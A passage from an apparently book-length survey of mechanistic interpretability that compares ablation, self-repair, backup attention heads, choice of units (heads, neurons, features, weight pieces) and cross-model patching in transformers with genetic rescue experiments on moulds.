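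The list of eight is also somewhat arbitrary. Wang and colleagues included heads that were outside the other groups and had an effect above 2% after the removal. Four behave much like name movers, but two copy both names equally and one favours "John". Heads 9.0 and 9.7 can't have changed their output in response to the loss. They run in parallel with 9.6 and 9.9, and before 10.0, so their input is the same with or without the name movers.

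Removing both groups together shows how much the single ablations miss.

| Heads removed | Losses from removing each head alone, added up | Loss from removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 known backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

The joint loss is 1.9 times the sum of the eleven separate losses. If we treat each group as one block, epistasis is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72, which is positive, as in an OR gate.

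Geneticists call two mutations synthetically lethal if an organism survives either one but dies with both. This can happen when two genes provide alternative ways of making something essential. Someone who tested the genes one at a time would conclude that the organism needs neither. GPT-2 small shows a milder form of this pattern, since about half of the margin remains after all eleven heads are removed.

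### Conditional co-ablation

The eleven-head experiment was possible because Wang and colleagues had already found the backups. Gong and colleagues propose a way to search for unknown ones, called conditional co-ablation. The experimenter chooses a set S of heads to remove, such as the name movers. They then ablate every other head u twice, once in the intact model and once with S already missing. The score is the growth in the head's effect:

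score of u = E(z_S − z_{S and u}) − E(z − z_u)

Here z is the vector of logits from the intact model, and a subscript lists what the experimenter has removed. E measures the size of a change in the logits as the variance of the change across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over prompts. Adding the same amount to every logit gives E = 0, as it should, because the probabilities stay the same.

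Gong and colleagues use an example with two candidates to show why the second ablation is needed. Suppose the only possible words are "Mary" and "John", and the logit for "John" is always 0. A main head raises the logit for "Mary" to 2. Candidate b does the same, but only if the main head is missing. Candidate n does nothing.

| Removed | Logit for "Mary" |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 |
| b | 2 |
| n | 2 |
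| Main head | 2 |
| Main head and b | 0 |
| Main head and n | 2 |

In the intact model, removing b or n has no effect, and gradients can't distinguish them either. With the main head missing, removing b lowers the logit by 2. The intact model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.88, so the score of b is 0.88 × 0.12 × 2², or about 0.42. The score of n is 0.

When S contains one head, the growth in the effect on the logits, before E converts it to a size, is exactly the epistasis between that head and u. When S contains three heads, the growth is the sum of all the interactions that involve u and at least one of the three, and the method does not separate the terms. For GPT-2 small, the method requires 283 ablation runs per prompt, far fewer than testing every pair of heads.

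Gong and colleagues tested whether the score ranks the eight known backups above the other 133 heads. A result of 1 means every backup ranks above every other head, and 0.5 is chance.

| Basis of the ranking | Result |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablating each head in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score from the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablating each head after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
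| Growth between the two ablations | 0.941 |

Among scores that estimate each head's importance separately, the best result was 0.665. A simpler measurement on the intact model, of how closely the size of a head's output varies with that of the name movers, reached 0.93. The intact model therefore contains more evidence about the backups than the gap between 0.665 and 0.941 suggests. This doesn't contradict the two-candidate example, because the measurement compares heads with one another.

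Despite the result of 0.941, the list has errors near the top, where only four of the first eight heads are among the eight known backups. Some of the other four may be real backups that the original threshold excluded.

The ranking depends on removing the name movers specifically, not on damage in general. Gong and colleagues took 5,000 random sets of three heads and chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the margin and overall change to the logits. Removing these sets instead of the name movers gave an average result of 0.40, slightly worse than guessing.

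They also tested whether the new heads make the circuit more complete. A complete circuit should respond to losing components as the whole model does. They removed the name movers from both the circuit and the whole model, and measured the circuit's incompleteness as the difference between the two drops in margin. Incompleteness was 0.47 for a circuit without backups and 0.24 after they added the eight top-ranked heads. Adding random heads gave 0.50, and Wang and colleagues' published circuit gave 0.30.

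A lower number does not guarantee a better choice of heads. Choosing heads only by their effect after the removal gave 0.18, but that selection included just one of the known backups.

No one has catalogued backups in other models, so Gong and colleagues used a different test on eight models with up to 8 billion parameters. They gave each model a repeated sequence of random tokens, removed four of the induction heads that help it continue the repetition, and then removed ten more heads chosen by conditional co-ablation. The total damage was 1.9 to 22.5 times as great as when the ten extra heads were random. But choosing the ten heads by a gradient-based score from the intact model did about as well on average (6.9 times, compared with 6.7 for conditional co-ablation). So far, conditional co-ablation has shown a clear advantage only in GPT-2 small.

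### How a model compensates within one run

A transformer compensates for an ablated head within a single run, with no change to its weights, whereas the mould strains that adapted to a missing supplement took days. The transformer's later components apply their usual operations to an input that lacks the ablated head's output. Researchers call this compensation self-repair and have found several causes.

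**Normalisation.** A model rescales the residual stream before computing the logits, dividing it by a number proportional to its length. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, point out that removing a head often shortens the stream, so the division shrinks everything else less. If r is the old divisor over the new one, then

change in logit = (r − 1) × original logit − r × the head's direct contribution

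This assumes the replacement output contributes nothing to the logit. Suppose the right word has a logit of 15, of which the head contributed 0.5, and r is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51, or −0.21, so rescaling alone offsets more than half of the 0.5 loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that, on the tokens where a head matters most, rescaling offsets around 30% of its contribution on average, though they consider this figure imprecise.

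Rescaling does not explain most of the backup heads' growth in GPT-2 small. When Gong and colleagues held the divisors at their original values, the known backup heads kept about 80% of their growth, and the ranking score improved from 0.941 to 0.983.

Some components lower the logit of a word that earlier components have promoted. Removing an earlier head can reduce this suppression, which hides part of the head's effect. Suppose one head adds 1 to a logit and a later component subtracts 0.7 in response. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

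McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found in *Copy Suppression* that head 10.7 attends to earlier words that the model is about to repeat and makes them less likely. Head 11.10 works the same way. After "All's fair in love and", for example, 10.7 lowers the logit for "love", which makes "war" more likely. In the Mary and John task, it lowers the logit for "Mary" because the name movers have promoted that name. When the researchers removed the name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10 accounted for 39% of the self-repair by later heads.

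The backup heads attend less to a name when the name movers are already copying it. Without the name movers, the backups attend to the name more and copy it themselves. McDougall and colleagues tested whether the backups respond to the name movers' output along the direction that raises the logit for "Mary". Removing that direction made little difference to most backups, so they must respond mainly to some other part of the output.

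Self-repair also occurs in other tasks. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated one attention layer at a time in a 7-billion-parameter model as it completed factual statements. When they ablated a middle layer, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. In some cases a later attention layer contributed more, and late MLPs that normally lower the favoured word's logit lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, a method that disables random parts of a network during training. Dropout therefore can't be the general cause of backups, as Wang and colleagues had guessed it was.

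Rushing and Nanda then studied single heads on ordinary text in several families of models. They found self-repair in many later heads, but the amount varied greatly between tokens and sometimes exceeded the loss. The neurons responsible also varied. When they ranked the neurons in one small model by how much each compensated for a particular head, no neuron was in the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens they examined. A list of backups made for one kind of prompt may therefore not apply to another.

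They also suggest, more speculatively, that models may have few dedicated backups. Several heads may be able to do the same job, and each does it only if no earlier head has. When they fed the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began to copy names, which supports this idea. But they also found that induction heads and previous-token heads do not seem to have replacements, which is evidence against a general rule.

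### Heads that lower the score

In the intact model, heads 10.7 and 11.10 reduce the margin, and patching either head's direct path to the logits raises it. But McDougall and colleagues found that 10.7 improves the model's predictions on general text, because it suppresses the word that earlier layers are about to repeat, which is often wrong. An experimenter who tested only this task might miss that benefit and call both heads defective.

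The closest idea in genetics is a suppressor mutation, a second mutation that relieves the effect of a first. Losing *GAL4* had this effect in yeast that lacked *GAL7*. A head that acted like *GAL4* would lower the score only after another head was removed, and removing it as well would restore the score.

Head 10.7 lowers the margin while the name movers are present, but Wang and colleagues found that it raises the margin slightly once those heads are removed. Removing head 10.7 would therefore raise the margin in the intact model and probably lower it in the model without name movers.

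### A rescue table for a model that compensates

Self-repair makes the measured losses smaller. Ablating the name movers lowers the margin by only 0.28, and this loss is the denominator of the recovery fraction, so a supplement that raised the margin by 0.1 for an unrelated reason would appear to recover 36% of the loss. An automatic search that kept only rows with a large loss would miss the name movers.

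The choice of supplement is another difficulty, as an experiment by Gong and colleagues shows. They ablated the name movers and set the eight known backups to their outputs from the intact model on the same prompt. This combines a block with a saved value, as a cell of a rescue table requires. The margin fell by another 0.57, because the backups had contributed little in the intact model and supplying their saved outputs cancelled the compensation.

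| Supplied while the name movers are ablated | Margin | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.29 | 0% |
| Name movers' saved outputs, to every later component | 2.57 | 100% |
| Known backups' saved outputs | 1.72 | about −200% |
| Name movers' saved outputs, to the logits only | about 4.8 | about 900% |

The second row follows automatically because it undoes the ablation. The last row is a prediction that adds the name movers' direct contribution of 2.52 to the margin and ignores normalisation. The backups would still compensate because the name movers' output would not reach them, so the model would in effect write the answer twice. The rule for the mould covers only growth or no growth, so −200% and 900% have no meaning under it.

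The inferred order of steps can also change. A mould makes ornithine before citrulline whichever arginine gene it has lost. In intact GPT-2 small, the name movers write most of the answer, but the backups write much of it when the name movers are missing. An experimenter who ablated the name movers first and then used the ablated model to fill in the rest of the table would put the backups at the last step.

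Each row would therefore have to specify a set of missing components instead of one, and there are far too many sets to test. Wang and colleagues tested some of them by removing the same heads from their circuit and from the whole model, then comparing the two margins. For random sets and for whole groups, such as all the name movers, the margins were close. But when they searched for the sets that caused the most disagreement, the margins differed by up to 3.09, which is 87% of the intact margin. Most of these sets mixed heads from several groups, and Wang and colleagues could not explain them.

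An experimenter can prevent some of the backup heads' compensation by holding later heads at their original outputs, as path patching does. The resulting table describes how the intact model produces its answer, whereas a table made with the later heads free to respond describes how the damaged model does. The two tables may put the computational steps in different orders.

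## Heads, neurons, features and weights: what counts as one part

Each row of a rescue table names a missing component, so the table depends on what counts as one component. Beadle and Tatum could cross a mutant mould with a normal strain to test whether the two differed in one gene, and the result didn't depend on what they believed about the pathway. The experimenter has no such test for a network and has to choose the unit. GPT-2 small, for example, has 12 layers, 144 attention heads and 36,864 MLP neurons, and any of these could be the unit. A network can also store a quantity along a direction that matches none of them.

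### Three features in two dimensions

A neuron is polysemantic if it encodes several concepts. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions (Li and Subramani, 2026, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*).

Suppose a layer has two neurons but needs to store three features, A, B and C. It can give them directions at equal angles around a circle:

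A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer stores the sum of the vectors for the features that are present. A later component reads a feature by taking the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's direction and setting any negative result to zero.

| Features present | Stored vector | Readings of A, B, C | Readings after removing A's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
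| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0.75, 0 |
| C | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0.75 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0, 0.75, 0 |
| B and C | (−1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0 |

Both neurons are polysemantic because the first responds to all three features and the second to B and C. The readings are exact when only one feature is present, so this arrangement works well if features rarely occur together.

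To remove A, the experimenter sets the part of the stored vector along A's direction to zero, which here is the same as zero-ablating the first neuron. This lowers the reading of B from 1 to 0.75 even when A is absent. When B and C occur together, the ablation erases both.

A rescue would make the error worse. When B and C are present, the saved value along A's direction is −1, and restoring that value brings back both readings. An experimenter who labelled that direction "A" could conclude that the network makes B and C from A, although none of the three features depends on another.

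A more careful removal would subtract only A's contribution, but that requires measuring how much of A is present, and the measurement can be wrong. When A and B occur together, the measured amount of A is 0.5, although the true amount is 1. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so most pairs of features can be much closer to perpendicular and interfere less than in this example.

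### Zero and mean ablation can pick different heads

Even when heads are the chosen unit, the result depends on what value replaces a head's output. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) notes that zero ablation removes both the head's average output and its variation, while mean ablation removes only the variation.

Suppose head P adds 5 to the logit for "Rome" on every prompt. Head Q adds 3 on prompts about Rome and subtracts 3 on equally many prompts about Paris, so its average is zero. On a Rome prompt, zero-ablating P lowers the logit by 5 and zero-ablating Q lowers it by 3, which makes P look more important. Mean-ablating P changes nothing, because it replaces 5 with 5, but mean-ablating Q still lowers the logit by 3, which makes Q look more important.

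The replacement value can also cause damage. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* distinguishes deletion, the loss of information about the prompt, from spoofing, in which the new value gives later components misleading information. Zero ablation, mean ablation and the least harmful constant all delete the same information, because none of the three values depends on the prompt, so any damage that zero or mean ablation causes beyond that of the least harmful constant must come from spoofing.

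On the Mary and John task, replacing the median component's output with the least harmful constant did 11% as much damage as zero ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation. So for a typical component, about nine-tenths of the damage from zero ablation came from using zero as the replacement value. The study also ranked components with a more careful test, which replaces an output with its value on the same sentence with different names. The rank correlation with this test was 0.59 for zero ablation and 0.83 for mean ablation.

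In other cases, zero and mean ablation agree closely. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed five heads from Llama 3.1 8B that mattered for mathematical word problems. Accuracy on those problems fell by 40.6 points with zero ablation and 36.3 with mean ablation, while general performance fell by one point with either. The five heads are therefore important under both methods, but the result doesn't show that a search using either method would have selected them. When Li and Subramani removed whole circuits of heads and MLP layers, the accuracy losses under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97.

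Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, ablated the 1% of residual stream entries that responded most to each of 67 grammatical patterns in seven models. On average, this lowered accuracy more than ablating random entries did.

The two methods should agree closely when a component's average output is near zero, because they then do almost the same thing. An experimenter can therefore measure the averages first to see whether the choice of method is likely to matter.

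### An ablation after the heads have mixed

An experimenter can also ablate the wrong thing. In GPT-2, an attention layer places the outputs of its heads side by side and multiplies the combined vector by one matrix before adding the product to the residual stream. Each number in the product can contain contributions from every head.

If two heads output 3 and 1, a matrix that computes their sum and difference produces 4 and 2. Removing the first head before the multiplication changes the result to 1 and −1. Setting the sum to zero after the multiplication gives 0 and 2, which removing either head alone would not produce.

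Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this second procedure in an existing program that was supposed to ablate single heads. Huang compared it with the correct one on GPT-2 small, using a task in which the model repeats a four-word sequence. Across the 144 heads, the effects measured by the two procedures correlated at only 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads shared no heads. In the smaller DistilGPT2, the correlation was 0.001, and the lists again did not overlap.

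Huang then tested the five heads from the correct procedure on new examples. Ablating one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for randomly chosen heads and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. The heads clearly matter for copying, but the same ablations also hurt the model on addition problems, and the difference between the two tasks could easily have arisen by chance. In a repeat with more examples, 27% of random sets of heads showed at least as large a difference.

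### Heads recur across tasks and neurons vary within them

An arginine mutant is useful because its loss is consistent and specific. Every culture of the strain needs arginine, and supplying arginine alone restores growth. Li and Subramani tested circuits for similar properties in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They used six tasks, including addition, true-or-false logic, the Mary and John task and school science questions.

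They estimated the importance of units with two gradient-based methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP), using heads and MLP layers as units in one analysis and neurons in another. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of units with the highest estimated importance. A task's circuit consisted of the units selected in at least half of its examples.

| Measure | Method | Heads and MLP layers | Neurons |
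|---|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| | RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's | EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| | RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

The circuits of heads and MLP layers are consistent across examples of a task but not specific to that task. Removing the circuit for addition harms performance on science questions about as much as removing the circuit for science questions does. In a rescue table, these circuits would resemble mutants that fail to grow on every medium, which geneticists could not have used to order the steps of a pathway. Ablating a task's neurons, by contrast, mainly harms that task, but few of the same neurons recur from one example to the next.

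The lack of specificity comes largely from shared MLP layers. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP layers. Under EAP-IG, circuits for two different tasks shared on average 56% of the components found in either. Circuits that the two methods found for the same task shared only 23%, so the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

Recurring components aren't necessarily important either. Removing the recurring neurons for the Mary and John task left the models' accuracy on it unchanged. A further test on Gemma 2 2B, with learned features as the units, suggests why. Removing the recurring features also did no harm, but removing each sentence's top features made the right name far less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template and that the features that select the name differ between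 sentences.

Li and Subramani point out that shared components need not be a defect of the method. Models may reuse general operations for many tasks, much as a cell uses one coenzyme in many reactions. An experimenter could still remove such a component and measure the effect, but couldn't assign the component to a single pathway.

### Many explanations of one small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether enough measurements would single out the right units, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. The main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. It was trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

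They searched for explanations in two ways. In the first, they tested every possible circuit by removing all the other neurons and connections and checking whether the circuit still computed XOR. They found 85 that did so perfectly. For each one, they looked for ways to label its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that agreed with the neurons' activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid labellings each, or 45,543 in total.

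In the second, Méloux and colleagues started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", and these algorithms have different intermediate values. They matched the intermediate values to groups of neurons, swapped in values from other inputs, and checked whether the network's output changed exactly as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

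These counts probably include many near-duplicates, because a circuit with one harmless extra neuron counts as a new circuit. But the two algorithms involve different intermediates, and both passed a strict form of the patching test. In the 1945 arginine work, the experimenters could not order the four genes before ornithine because they lacked supplements. Here the experimenters could read and replace every value in the network, but they still couldn't determine which of the two algorithms it used.

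Larger networks made the problem worse. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matched algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Training one network on more logic functions at once, up to about four, reduced the counts, perhaps because the network had less unused capacity. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

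Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the explanation. Méloux and colleagues note that an explanation may be good enough if it lets people predict and change the network's behaviour. A rescue table should do more, because it should identify the steps the network uses. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out, but do not show that any criterion would leave only one explanation.

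### Seventy-five circuits for copying

Different circuits found in language models may describe the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used a task in which the model reads a sequence such as "A B C D", later sees "A B C" again and must predict "D". They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a mixed control. They ran the search method ACDC three times for each of these five conditions on each of five Pythia models, which had 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and obtained 75 circuits.

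The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, and the circuits for rare tokens were larger. But connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa, so the difference doesn't show that the model copies rare words in a special way. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core of connections shared by most conditions achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches under the *same* condition also gave different circuits.

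Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the variation to the search. As with the OR gate, ACDC keeps only one of two interchangeable connections, and a small difference in the data can determine which. To check that their tests could detect a real difference in components, they trained small transformers to follow two rules that used different ones, and the tests detected the difference.

They also found that a common way of testing circuits hides the variation. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, including those the search rejected. This raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

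The result is less discouraging than the one for XOR, because it suggests a stable mechanism behind the unstable diagrams. An experimenter could repeat the search and use as blocks only the connections that appear in most runs. But the study covers only copying and, more briefly, subject-verb agreement. Its units are connections between whole heads and MLP layers, and it did not test whether features inside those components differ between rare and common words.

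### Neurons and learned features

Despite superposition, single neurons can be practical units. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between verb forms, as in "The athlete that the managers like". Setting all but about 200 MLP neurons to their average values preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the right form. Ablating those 200 instead removed nearly all of it.

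According to Arora and colleagues, earlier work was wrong to use the output of the MLP layer, where the second matrix has already mixed the neurons. Circuits there were about 100 times larger than circuits built from the neurons before that matrix. At that earlier point, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which favors keeping different quantities in different neurons. They ranked the neurons with RelP, which closed the remaining gap between neurons and learned features.

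This approach needs no extra training, and a neuron is a real part of the network that an experimenter can delete from the weights. Arora and colleagues also found small sets of neurons that map a city to its state in the Dallas question, so neurons could serve as blocks in a two-step rescue table. But deleting a neuron removes everything it does. Li and Subramani's results also suggest that a set chosen on one group of sentences may miss neurons that matter on others.

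A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to separate features that share neurons. This small additional network converts a layer's state into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the state from that list. Each number is the amount of one learned feature, which has its own direction. In the example with A, B and C, a good SAE would estimate the amount of each, so the experimenter could subtract A without changing B.

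The reconstruction is imperfect. In Li and Subramani's test on Gemma 2 2B, it missed between 6% and 53% of the variance, depending on the layer. They added the missing part back unchanged so that the intact model gave its usual answers, but some of the information they meant to remove by ablating a feature may have survived in that part. A larger SAE can also split one feature into several narrower ones, so the number of units depends partly on the size the experimenter chose.

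The gain over neurons was mixed. Circuits of features were about a tenth as large, averaging 226 features compared with 2,242 neurons, but they were about equally specific. Only 17% of an example's feature circuit recurred across the task, compared with 9% for neurons. Ablating a feature is also more like removing a compound from a cell than removing the gene for an enzyme, because the weights that compute the feature remain and a later layer may compute it again.

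### Dividing the weights

A mutation changes inherited instructions, and a network's closest equivalent to those is its weights. Parameter decomposition aims to split the weights into parts. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the computation this takes by dividing each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, each of which responds to one direction in its input and writes along one direction in its output.

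In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter version to a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model. Their method ended with 9,972 active pieces, and the model needed about 205 of them at any one token. The pieces and a small remainder add up exactly to the original weights.

Under this method, a piece counts as unnecessary on an input only if the experimenter can remove it in any combination with other unnecessary pieces without changing the output. Suppose one piece adds 2 to a logit and another subtracts 2. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so both count as necessary. If two pieces are backups for each other, and either could do the job alone, removing both would change the output. At least one must therefore count as necessary, although the choice between them may be arbitrary.

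The pieces satisfy the rule only approximately, since no one can test every combination. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept just the pieces marked as necessary, the model's predictions became about as poor as they had been after 12% of its training. A short search for the most damaging combination of "unnecessary" pieces made the predictions moderately worse, and a longer search destroyed them. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good decomposition need not survive every such search, but the pieces in this one are still far from cleanly separable.

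The attention layers gave the clearest evidence about units. Most pieces there spanned several heads, including those that attend to the previous token. Ablating one head at a time would therefore remove parts of several pieces but no whole piece.

Ablating a piece of the weights resembles a mutation more closely than ablating a feature does, because the experimenter can remove the piece permanently. Bushnaq and colleagues rewrote by hand a part of the model involved in predicting emotions, and showed that such edits can have predictable effects. However, their test of necessity covers one input at a time, while a permanent deletion would affect every input.

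### Transformers with mostly zero weights

Another approach is to train a network to have few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron could then affect few others, which made the network less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

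The smallest circuits found in the models for 20 simple tasks were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model with the same overall prediction loss. The models could still do a task when everything outside its circuit was fixed at its average value, but their performance fell severely when only the circuit was ablated.

One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first layer, one neuron detects that a token is a quotation mark, and another records whether it is single or double. A head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text.

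This circuit would suit a rescue experiment. An experimenter could ablate the neuron that records the type of mark, then supply its saved value to the head, which should restore the right closing mark. The same supplement should not repair the loss of the detecting neuron, because the head would lack the signal that determines where it attends. The two signals are separate branches that join, like the two halves of thiamin, so neither comes before the other.

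Gao and colleagues also used their understanding of another circuit to predict a failure. This circuit judges how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding tokens, so a long list should dilute the signal and lead the model to misjudge the depth. The model did make this mistake on long lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

Ablation acts more like a mutation here because removing a neuron directly disturbs only a few others. Still, the quotation circuit is not completely separate from the rest of the network. Its four main parts have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only nine of them. Some of the circuit's neurons also respond to other things in ordinary code.

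Sparse models are very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them to match the best ordinary models. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, as of November 2026 researchers still found it difficult to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues have also trained sparse models to imitate an existing ordinary model layer by layer, but those results are preliminary, and a block in the imitation may not correspond to a block in the original.

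### Confining a skill to chosen weights

Gradient routing lets researchers choose in advance where a network learns something. During training, each example normally adjusts weights throughout the network. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues blocked some of these adjustments so that chosen examples could change only chosen parts.

In one experiment, researchers trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and reconstruct them. During training, images of 0 to 4 could change only how the network used the first 16 numbers, and images of 5 to 9 only the last 16. The researchers then trained a separate decoder on the last 16 numbers alone. It reconstructed 5 to 9 well but produced nearly the same image for every 0 to 4, so the last 16 numbers contained little information about those digits. This is stronger evidence of separation than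 a failed output from the original network, because the new decoder could have learned to use any information that remained.

For language, they trained a model with 28 million parameters on children's stories and added extra neurons to some layers. They directed what the model learned from stories about forests and trees towards the extra neurons, then deleted those neurons. The model lost much of its ability with such stories, and brief retraining did not easily restore it. When only some of the forest stories had labels, this worked better than leaving the labelled stories out of training. The method also worked on a model with 700 million parameters.

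When training directs labelled material to one part of a network, related material moves there too, even without labels. In one model, Cloud and colleagues directed learning about the word "California" into one entry of the residual stream, and "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that entry. This helps someone who wants to remove a whole subject, but the experimenter does not fully control the unit's boundaries.

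Of these methods, gradient routing makes ablation most like a mutation. The deletion is permanent, its location is known in advance, and the lost ability is hard to recover. A short retraining afterwards lets the network adjust to the deletion, as a mutant mould has adjusted to its mutation since it was a spore. However, the experimenter has to choose the ability beforehand and train a new network. Beadle and Tatum used mutations to discover units that the mould already had, whereas gradient routing creates the unit. A clean ablation therefore confirms that the training worked but provides little evidence about how an ordinary network divides its computation.

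## Moving parts between trained models: the test of separate inheritance

When Beadle and Tatum crossed a mutant mould with a normal strain, half the spores inherited the working gene, and it worked in each of them. The closest equivalent for a neural network is to move a part into another trained network and see whether it does the same job there. Ablating the part in its original network does not show whether it would work elsewhere.

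An experimenter can move either a part's output or its weights from one network to another. Moving the output is like cross-feeding, because the second network receives a product without gaining the means to make it. Moving the weights is closer to crossing in a gene.

### Activations from a fine-tuned model

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) moved outputs between models on an entity-tracking task. The prompt lists the contents of seven boxes, as in "The apple is in box F, the computer is in Box Q", and ends with "Box F contains the". The language model Llama-7B gave the right object 66% of the time. Two versions trained further on arithmetic, Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, did so 82% of the time.

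In Llama-7B, the researchers found a circuit of 72 attention heads in four groups. Structure readers collect information about each box, position detectors find where the right object is, position transmitters carry that position to the end of the prompt, and value fetchers use it to copy the object. With all other heads ablated, the same 72 heads gave 73% accuracy in Goat-7B and 72% in FLoat-7B. The circuits found separately in those two models had 175 heads and roughly contained the original one.

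To find the source of the improvement, Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching. They ran a fine-tuned model and Llama-7B on the same prompt and replaced the output of one group of heads in Llama-7B with the corresponding output from the fine-tuned model. Patching only the value fetchers raised Llama-7B's accuracy by 16 points, matching the fine-tuned models. Patching the position transmitters also improved accuracy substantially.

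The value fetchers are the last group in the circuit, so their outputs include the effect of any improvement in earlier groups. The full recovery therefore does not show that training improved the value fetchers themselves. It does show that Llama-7B can use the fine-tuned model's activations, even though training could have changed how the model encodes the object.

Later work shows why such hybrids need controls. *Represented but misread* (2026) swapped states between base models and their fine-tuned versions. In one case, the fine-tuned model's states lowered the base model's score to −0.48, although the fine-tuned model scored −0.04, so the hybrid behaved in a way that neither model did alone.

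*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) controls for this in a study of addition. It feeds states from the early layers of one checkpoint (a saved stage of training) into the later layers of another. The measured effect is

effect of the carry = score with states from a problem with the opposite carry − score with states from the same problem

Both terms involve crossing between checkpoints, so subtracting one from the other cancels out any general damage the crossing causes. The results on 15 pairs of problems did not support the idea that later training had added an easily isolated representation of the carry.

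### Repairing one task with another task's circuit

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) applied an idea from one task to another within a single model, GPT-2 Medium. They used the Mary and John task and Colored Objects, in which the prompt describes three objects of different colours and asks for the colour of one. On Colored Objects, the model always named one of the three colours but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time.

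About 78% of the most important heads were the same for both tasks. In Colored Objects, however, the inhibition heads attended to all the colours without attending more to the wrong ones. Merullo and colleagues therefore made three inhibition heads split their attention equally between the two wrong colours. They did the same with a negative mover head, which lowers the logit of whichever token it attends to.

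| Heads redirected | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover head | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

All the answers that had been right stayed right. However, the experimenters had to know the right answer to direct the heads at the wrong ones. Redirecting the negative mover head comes close to supplying the answer, because that head acts directly on the logits. The result for the inhibition heads is more informative, because redirecting them made later mover heads attend less to the wrong colours, as the Mary and John circuit predicts.

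Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model fails because information about which object the question concerns is not ready when the inhibition heads need it. This resembles Biran and colleagues' explanation of failures on two-step questions.

The repair shows that a group of heads can serve a second task if it receives the right signal, but it doesn't show how common such reuse is. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) describes a later test in which the Mary and John circuit carried over to reworded prompts but gained connections. It concludes that researchers should assume neither reuse nor its failure in a new setting.

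### Copying the weights

In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) copied the weights of single heads and neurons from instruction-tuned models into the corresponding base models. They argue that a component can look important in activation patching because it collects or amplifies signals from elsewhere, even if its own weights do not contain the skill. The value fetchers might be components of this kind.

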